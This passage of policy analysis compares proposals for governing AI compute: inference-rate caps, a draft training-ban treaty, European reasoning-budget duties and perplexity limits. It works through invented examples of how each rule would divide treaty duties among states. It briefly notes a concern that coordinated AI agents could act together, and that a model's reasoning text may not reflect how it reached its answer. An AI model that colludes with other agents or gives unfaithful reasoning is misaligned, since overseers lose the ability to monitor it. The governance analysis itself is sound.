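This total counts a FLOP of inference the same as a FLOP of training, but in practice training would make up most of it. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a single answer would need about 5 × 10^15 tokens of reasoning to reach the first cap. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would take more than 13 years to generate that many. Only the second cap would restrict inference much.

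Aguirre defines the inference rate as the additional computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last output. For a network running steadily, Aguirre approximates this rate in the appendix as the speed of the whole cluster, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. But the definition and the approximation can give very different rates when a cluster runs many agents.

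One agent using the 100-billion-parameter model at 35 tokens a second performs 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so about 14 million agents would reach the cap. If each agent serves a separate customer, no agent's output depends on another's, and each has its own very low rate under the definition. If all 14 million work on one project and read each other's results, their rates are added together. The cap would apply to the coordinated fleet but not to the separate agents, which fits the concern that agents in close contact can spread bad habits or act together.

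Applying the definition would require tracing which agents had read which outputs. Aguirre proposes that regulators assume a connection unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. This assumption prevents easy evasion, but it could lead regulators to treat an ordinary commercial service as one enormous system.

Chips would enforce the caps by shutting down unless a remote "governor" kept renewing their permission to run. Aguirre argues that current AI chips have the hardware needed for a first version. Ansari cites a less optimistic estimate for secure metering, which implies that the caps could not start at full strength for several years unless governments accepted less secure meters.

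Aguirre acknowledges other drawbacks. As chips get faster, smaller clusters would reach the reporting thresholds. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation, so regulators might have to lower the caps. Some people would object to the monitoring. No government has adopted either cap.

### A training ban that allows inference

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets limits only on training. It drafts the articles of a treaty led by the United States and China.

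| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on models that predate the treaty | Prohibited |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

These limits are far below current practice. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the highest limit.

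The draft covers the chips used for inference, though it doesn't cap inference itself. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that it was running existing models and not training new ones. The size limit applies to memory as well as arithmetic, which makes a large difference for chips like the H20. A hundred H20s would stay under the arithmetic limit, but 14, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

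Scher and colleagues leave inference unrestricted, partly to preserve the benefits of current AI and partly because restricting it "would require more invasive measures". Their reasoning depends on stopping development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that can automate a substantial part of AI research. If such a model already exists, they write, governments must control inference too.

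The draft dates from November 2025, and that condition is harder to rely on now. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured test network without help, and OpenAI's agents do part of the company's research. Neither fact proves that a model could cause a catastrophe. But if states signed the draft today, it would stop the next generation of models while still letting operators run as many copies of current models as their chips allowed.

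The draft agreement is also vulnerable to improvements in how inference is used. Scher and colleagues warn that such an innovation would pose a major risk to the agreement, perhaps with little notice. The draft would restrict research that advances frontier AI, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. An operator might be able to make an existing model considerably more capable without a training run for inspectors to find.

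No state has taken up the draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### Reasoning budgets in European rules

The European Union addresses inference in model testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. According to Ord, it "requires that developers account for inference compute" when they assess risk.

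The provision matters because a quick test can miss what a model does with more time, as AISI's hacking tests showed. But it concerns how a developer tests one model, and the result would be the same whether the company later ran a thousand copies or ten million.

Ord also considers changing the threshold. Regulators could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it further to make use of long reasoning. This rule would cover DeepSeek-R1. But regulators would have to judge which kinds of extra training qualified, so the rule would be much less clear than a single number. Regulators could also classify models by what they can do when tested with a large amount of inference compute. Ord thinks the AI Act would allow this but California's SB 53 would not.

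In 2026 Caparelli Piochi proposed adding three duties to the European code:

- Developers would declare the maximum reasoning budget a user can select for each call to the model. Signed technical specifications and logs would support the declaration.
- They would run tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum.
- In high-risk applications, they would keep the full reasoning text and let auditors read it on request.

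The declared maximum applies to each call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task. With a limit of 64,000 tokens per call, 300 calls could use 19 million tokens without breaking the limit. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents compound the problem and notes that total inference can far exceed training compute, though this happens only across a very large number of tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, would need to run about 2.5 million tasks of that size to match its training compute.

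The duties would be hardest to apply to downloadable models, because the developer doesn't control how others run them. Caparelli Piochi would ask those developers to publish the information with the model instead. Reading a model's reasoning text may also be unreliable, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The EU has not adopted these duties. They would help an evaluator judge a model, but a treaty body could not get a national total by adding up maximum budgets, because a budget doesn't show how often anyone uses it. The logs could supply that total if providers also recorded how many tokens each call used.

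### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry agree on limits using a measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The measure comes from pre-training. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Then

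loss = average of −ln(p) over the text

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

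Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not pass an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed the same general approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits would change over time, and Downes (2026) objected that this amounts to having no limits.

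Loss has an advantage over any count of FLOP. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its training total halves but its loss stays the same. Aguirre's caps would need regular adjustment for that kind of progress, unlike a limit on loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Developers calculate loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't include what a model gains at that stage. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length, so some of that difference probably comes from inference compute.

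Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. If an agreement capped only pre-training, they would shift computation to reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference and which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Developers' scores are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic. A common test text would fix that, but a developer could train on it and lower its score without improving the model. Altman and Brockman name no outside body to check the figures, while Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. A treaty would need checks that rival governments trusted, and neither company has proposed any. By early December the developers had not agreed on a limit.

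### What would change each measure

The proposals measure different things, so a change in how a developer uses its chips can matter a great deal under one and not at all under another. Suppose a developer has 200,000 H100s, half training models and half running agents. The table shows whether each of three changes would affect the quantity that each rule or proposal measures.

| What is measured | Training chips switch to running agents | Each call uses ten times more reasoning | Separate agents join one project |
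|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip performance (Diffusion rule) | No | No | No |
| Inference rate (Aguirre) | Yes, if the agents are connected | No, if the chips stay the same | Yes |
| Training compute (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, training stops | No | No |
| Maximum reasoning budget (Caparelli Piochi) | No | Yes, if the maximum rises | No |
| Pre-training loss (Pachocki) | No | No | No |

Total chip performance stays the same in all three cases, so inspectors can account for the whole stock without separating training from inference. But this count gives the same weight to chips that rank advertisements as to chips that run hacking agents, and it doesn't show whether a country has a model worth worrying about.

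Aguirre's rate is the only measure in the table that changes when agents start working together. It reflects how fast and at what scale one system could act, which a yearly total of computation would not show. However, a cap on each system doesn't limit a country's total, because a state could host a thousand systems just below the cap. A treaty could use the chip stock to divide duties between states and a rate cap to restrict individual systems. The stock could be counted with existing methods, but the rate cap would have to wait for secure meters and a workable test of which agents belong to the same system.

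## Counting rules compared on a worked example

If a treaty divided duties by chip stock, a chip that serves customers would count as much as one that trains models. If it copied the thresholds now in law, the first chip would count for nothing. Other rules lie between the two, and the account could use any of these five:

- Training only: the account adds up the chips each state uses for R&D, meaning all model-making, and ignores the rest.
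- Whole chip stock: every AI chip counts equally, whatever it is doing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close, because it defines AI chips to include those for inference and would monitor them all, but its FLOP limits apply only to training.
- Weighted sum: a state's total is T + wI, where T is its R&D compute, I is its inference compute and w is the inference weight.
- Inference above a threshold: R&D counts in full, but inference counts only if the model being run exceeds a set level of capability or training compute.
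- Separate totals: the account keeps one total for training and another for inference, each with its own duties. Of the eight proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, two set one limit on training FLOP and another on FLOP/s, though as caps and not as a way to share out duties.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose three states hold all the world's AI chips, in millions of H100-equivalents:

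| State | R&D | Inference | Total | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| B | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 20% |
| C | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |
| All | 6.85 | 7.65 | 14.5 | 53% |

A divides its chips evenly between developing and running models, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. B mostly develops models and has few customers. C develops very little but runs a lot of AI. For the threshold rule, suppose A and B run only models above the threshold, while C uses 0.5 million of its 2.25 million inference chips to run such models.

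| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only (w = 0) | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Whole chip stock | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Inference above a threshold | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Separate totals: training | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Separate totals: inference | 65% | 5% | 29% |

If the treaty shared out 1,000 days of inspection a year, C's allocation would rise from about 36 days under the training-only rule to 172 with w = 1. B's would fall from 234 days to 138, and A's only from 730 to 690.

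A state's share rises with w if its ratio of inference to R&D is higher than the ratio for all states together, which here is 7.65 ÷ 6.85, or about 1.12. A's ratio is 1, so its share barely moves. B's is 0.25 and C's is 9. B and C therefore have most to gain or lose from the choice of w, and they change places where

1.6 + 0.4w = 0.25 + 2.25w

which gives w ≈ 0.73.

No measurement can determine whether the right weight, w, is above or below 0.73. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a conversion for single models that would add only "above-optimal" inference to the training total, expressed as the training compute it replaces. Like any exchange rate for a single task, this conversion can't set w for a country. Negotiators would have to agree on w, and B and C would each know whether they wanted it above or below 0.73.

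### The whole stock and the threshold

The whole-stock rule gives the same result as w = 1 only because every chip in the example does R&D or inference on the models the treaty is concerned with. If A also had 2 million H100-equivalents used to select advertisements, its share of the whole stock would rise from 69% to 73%, and C's would fall from 17% to 15%. A could convert those chips, so a count that includes them measures what A could do at short notice.

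The threshold rule gives A 78%, more than it would have at any value of w, because the rule removes most of C's inference from the world total and none of A's. It also makes a country's share change abruptly when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the European 10^25 FLOP, and C's other 1.75 million inference chips run a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If C replaces that model with one slightly above the threshold, its share rises from 6% to 17% with no new chips.

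C could also fine-tune its existing model. Adding 14% to the training compute would bring the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, but whether that puts the model over the threshold depends on whether the treaty counts fine-tuning. The European total includes it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive that figure from a published scaling law, which implies that a model needs about 14.4% more compute to reduce its test loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. Under their rule, C's model would stay below the threshold, so C would have a good reason to stop at 14%.

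A fixed threshold also loses its effect over time. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow sixteenfold in two years, and a growing share of the models in ordinary use exceeds any fixed threshold. Unless the treaty body kept raising the threshold, the rule would approach the weighted sum with w = 1.

### What a label is worth

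Under any rule that treats R&D and inference differently, a state can change its share by reclassifying its chips. If B reports 0.5 million of its R&D chips as inference, its entry in the account falls by 0.5 × (1 − w) million, so a lower weight w gives a larger reduction.

| Inference weight | B's share, reported correctly | B's share after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 23% | 17% |
| w = 0.5 | 17% | 15% |
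| w = 1 | 14% | 14% |
| w = 1.5 | 12% | 13% |

At w = 0, B avoids about 60 days of inspection. A takes on 57 of them, so A would have the strongest interest in checking B's figures. At w = 1, relabelling achieves nothing. If w is greater than 1, B would do better to report inference as R&D.

Without changing what any chip does, B could declare that some of its rollout chips were answering users, because generating rollouts for reinforcement learning looks the same as serving customers. Heim and colleagues separate a job's class (training or inference) from its magnitude (how much compute it uses), which cloud providers can estimate from billing data. Relabelling changes only the class, so it doesn't affect the total under a rule that weights both classes equally. That rule depends on magnitude, which is easier to check than class.

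Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe the same weakness in rules for single models. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3. By their account, DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, but the budget excludes the cost of training R1. They would count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, and require an itemised report that an auditor can check. If states had to file such reports, B would have to say which jobs its 0.5 million "inference" chips were doing and for whom. B could still lie, but the lie would have to be detailed and agree with customers' bills.

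Even at a weight of 1, B could lower its share by mislabelling chips, because the account can still exclude some work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it. This exemption would naturally cover the monitoring of agents. But if B could pass off 0.5 million chips as exempt monitoring, its share at w = 1 would fall from 14% to 11%. To guard against this, Casper and colleagues would make developers justify each exemption in a form that auditors can review. The whole-stock rule avoids the problem by allowing no exemptions, so it counts monitoring too.

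If training and inference are totalled separately, work that B relabels from training to inference still counts. B's share of training would fall from 23% to 17%, but its share of inference would rise from 5% to 11%. Casper and colleagues recommend something similar for single models, with independent thresholds for cost and compute so that each can act as a failsafe for the other. Separate totals stop protecting against relabelling if one set of duties is much lighter. For example, B would still relabel if training meant intrusive inspection and inference meant only an annual form.

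### Adding and multiplying

All the rules with a single total add R&D to inference, with some or all of the inference left out. This is convenient, but it may be the wrong arithmetic. If training determines how dangerous a model is and inference determines how much it is used, the two should multiply:

risk from use = sum over all models of (hazard per unit of inference × inference)

Multiplying a model's danger by the amount of compute running it gives a score of zero both to a dangerous model that nobody runs and to a harmless one running on a million chips. Adding the two quantities would give both models a positive score. Ord supports including quantity, arguing that the number of copies a developer can run determines the size of a new model's immediate impact on the world.

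Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A's models have a hazard of 1 per unit of inference and B's have 0.5. C's chips stay the same, but the models running on them change.

| Models that C runs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as hazardous as A's (1) | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| One-tenth at 1, the rest at 0.05 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| All low-hazard (0.05) | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Any (weighted sum, w = 1) | 69% | 14% | 17% |

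C's share ranges from 2% to 30% across the cases, but the weighted sum always gives it 17%. In the mixed case, the tenth of C's chips that run hazardous models account for more than two-thirds of its score. The sum overstates C's contribution several times over if C mostly runs small models that translate documents, and understates it if C runs huge numbers of A's best hacking agents.

The threshold rule looks better in this comparison. For inference, it is a version of the product in which the treaty body rounds each model's hazard to 0 or 1. This rounding is very crude, but it separates the translation service from the hacking agents, and no value of w can do that.

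The product also has a serious gap, because it measures only the risk from present use. In the example, B does 23% of the world's R&D but scores 3% or 4% because it runs so little inference. If B trained the most dangerous model in the world but had not yet switched it on, that model would add nothing to B's score. Yet someone could steal it, or B could deploy it within days, and B's research also brings the next model closer. A treaty meant to cover future models too needs a separate term for development, which is a better reason to keep two totals than any argument about relabelling.

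### A formula that multiplies

The 2025 theory of inference scaling by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues proposes a measure that is a product in disguise. They argue that because inference and training can partly replace each other, it "seems prudent to include inference in any measure used to quantify performance". They suggest

a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute)

and call it straightforward but imperfect. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so the score rises and falls with (training compute)^a × (inference compute)^b.

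The measure was designed to approximate what a model can do, and its logarithmic form causes problems if a treaty body uses it to divide duties among countries. With a = b = 1 and chips counted singly, the base-10 logarithmic scores are 13.40 for A, 11.81 for B and 11.75 for C. Dividing duties in proportion to those scores would give A 36% and the other two 32% each, although A has five times as many chips as B. Counting the chips in thousands would change the shares. The treaty body would have to convert the scores back from logarithms before dividing duties. The shares would then be 76% for A, 12% for B and 11% for C with a and b both one-half, and A's share would be 95% with both equal to 1.

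Even then, the result doesn't depend on which models C runs. The formula multiplies C's inference by C's own R&D, but A may have trained the models that C runs. A state with no R&D would score zero however many agents it ran. The formula should instead multiply each model's inference by that model's hazard, so the account has to record which model each chip is running and how hazardous that model is.

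### Why hazard is hard to score

Training compute is the obvious substitute for hazard because it is already known for many models, but hazard does not rise smoothly with it, and the relation between them changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved suddenly. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. The article also cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. After two years, the same FLOP would therefore produce a model that once needed about six times as much.

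Testing each model directly would be better, but the result depends on what the testers add to it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ways to make a model more capable after its developer has finished training it:

- More inference: a new technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as o3-mini on its high reasoning setting.
- Better surrounding software: Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
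- Restricted assets: a government could combine a model with classified data, such as a list of vulnerabilities that it has never disclosed.

Restricted assets are particularly hard to handle in a national account because the same model could be far more hazardous in one country than in another. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. No state will give a treaty body its classified data for inspectors to measure the effect, and the developer can't test for it either.

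Hazard per unit may also depend on how widely people use a model. If one model runs most of a country's services, a single flaw affects all of them at once, and agents trading with one another can turn a small error into a chain of failures. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can predict such effects from tests of the model alone. Doubling the inference could more than double the risk, in which case multiplying inference by a fixed hazard per unit would underestimate it.

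The account would be very sensitive to these errors. If testers give C's models a hazard of 0.05 when the true value is 0.5, the account shows C's share as 2% instead of 18%. That error changes C's share slightly more than moving w from 0 to 1 does. The product therefore replaces one arbitrary number, w, with many uncertain hazard scores, and each model's developer would have a reason to argue for a low score.

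Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, a more modest question that developers increasingly ask already. A treaty body could fix the budget and tools, run the same tests on every widely used model, and sort the models into a few broad bands. Scores would then be comparable between countries, but they would still be minimum estimates, and the bands would be too coarse to settle whether B or C should rank second.

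### Including inference or filtering by training

The theory paper argues for a single measure, while Watson's *Beyond Compute* scores each AI system from 0 to 10 on thirteen factors and adds the scores using fixed weights. Inference compute has a weight of 9%, training compute 7%, and autonomy and emergent capabilities 11% each. Other factors include deceptiveness, tool use and how openly the system is available.

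The range of factors is useful because it covers much of what makes hazard hard to judge from compute. But the paper gives no derivation for the percentages, and adding thirteen factors has the same flaw as adding two. A system with the maximum score on everything except inference would still get 9.1 out of 10, even if nobody ran it. To get a national total, the treaty body would have to multiply each system's score by its amount of use, so it would be using a product again.

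Those who prefer training compute mostly want it as a first filter. Lennart Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, values it because developers can't easily reduce it without making the model less capable. He sees it as a way for governments to notice the most advanced models and act if necessary. He thinks rules on how models are used should handle many of the later effects.

Under domestic law, a regulator can examine each model that the filter picks out, but an account that divides duties has no later stage to correct it. If it records C at 4%, C carries 4% of the burden, regardless of what its fleet is doing. The defenders' best answer is the threshold rule, which uses training compute as they intended, to select the models whose use should count. Ansari takes a similar view of domestic rules, accepting training compute as a useful first screen but not as a complete regime.

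Goemans and colleagues consider another objection, that progress in the underlying models may remain the main limit on what AI can do. They accept that rules on models remain relevant, and argue only that other rules are needed as well. The objection is stronger for hazard than for quantity. Even if better training explained every improvement in capability, C would still be running more than five times as much inference as B.

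Providers could supply much of the data for an inference total. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record token use for each request, and that the companies whose models produce reasoning tokens list them separately. These are billing records, so they leave out most of the inference a company runs for itself. A treaty body would also need a way to convert tokens into chips or FLOP.

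### Charging countries for AI they did not build

C has an obvious objection to any rule that counts inference. It trained almost none of the models it runs, had no say in how A designed them, and may just be using AI in its hospitals and offices. Yet moving from w = 0 to w = 1 multiplies C's share by nearly five and lowers the share of A, which built the models and earns the profits.

The rules Casper and colleagues propose for developers offer some support for this view. They would exempt the compute behind openly available resources that a developer obtains for free, partly because anyone can use those resources without effort. By that reasoning, if C downloads A's model, A's training compute should not be attributed to C. But none of the five rules attributes it to C. They count the operations C runs on its own chips, and a model isn't safe to run on two million chips just because it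 was free to download.

The complaint is stronger for small users than for C, which has more chips than B and is hardly a mere consumer of AI. A treaty could exempt the first 0.1 million H100-equivalents of inference in every state. A country with 0.05 million would then have none of its inference counted, while C's share at w = 1 would stay at about 17%.

C has a stronger case on hazard. A chose how capable to make the models and which safeguards to build in, while C can control only how many copies run and who uses them. The treaty could therefore divide the charge for C's inference between them. If all of C's inference used A's models and half of it counted toward A, the shares at w = 1 would be 77% for A, 14% for B and 9% for C. This would be reasonable where A's companies still control the models, but it works poorly for downloadable models, whose copies A can't control.

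Separate totals for training and inference would answer the complaint differently, by changing the kind of duty C bears. C would carry 4% of the training duties, such as inspections of large runs and protection against theft. It would carry 29% of the inference duties, such as identifying large customers, reporting incidents and being able to shut a fleet down. C can carry out all of the inference duties without having built a model.

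Separate totals would not make C's burden much smaller if the treaty split its 1,000 inspection days equally between training and inference. C would receive about 165 days, almost the same as with w = 1, because an equal split is equivalent to setting w at 6.85 ÷ 7.65, or about 0.9. If training got 80% of the days, the equivalent w would be about 0.22 and C would receive 88 days. Negotiators who chose separate totals to avoid arguing about w would have the same argument when they decided how heavy each set of duties should be.
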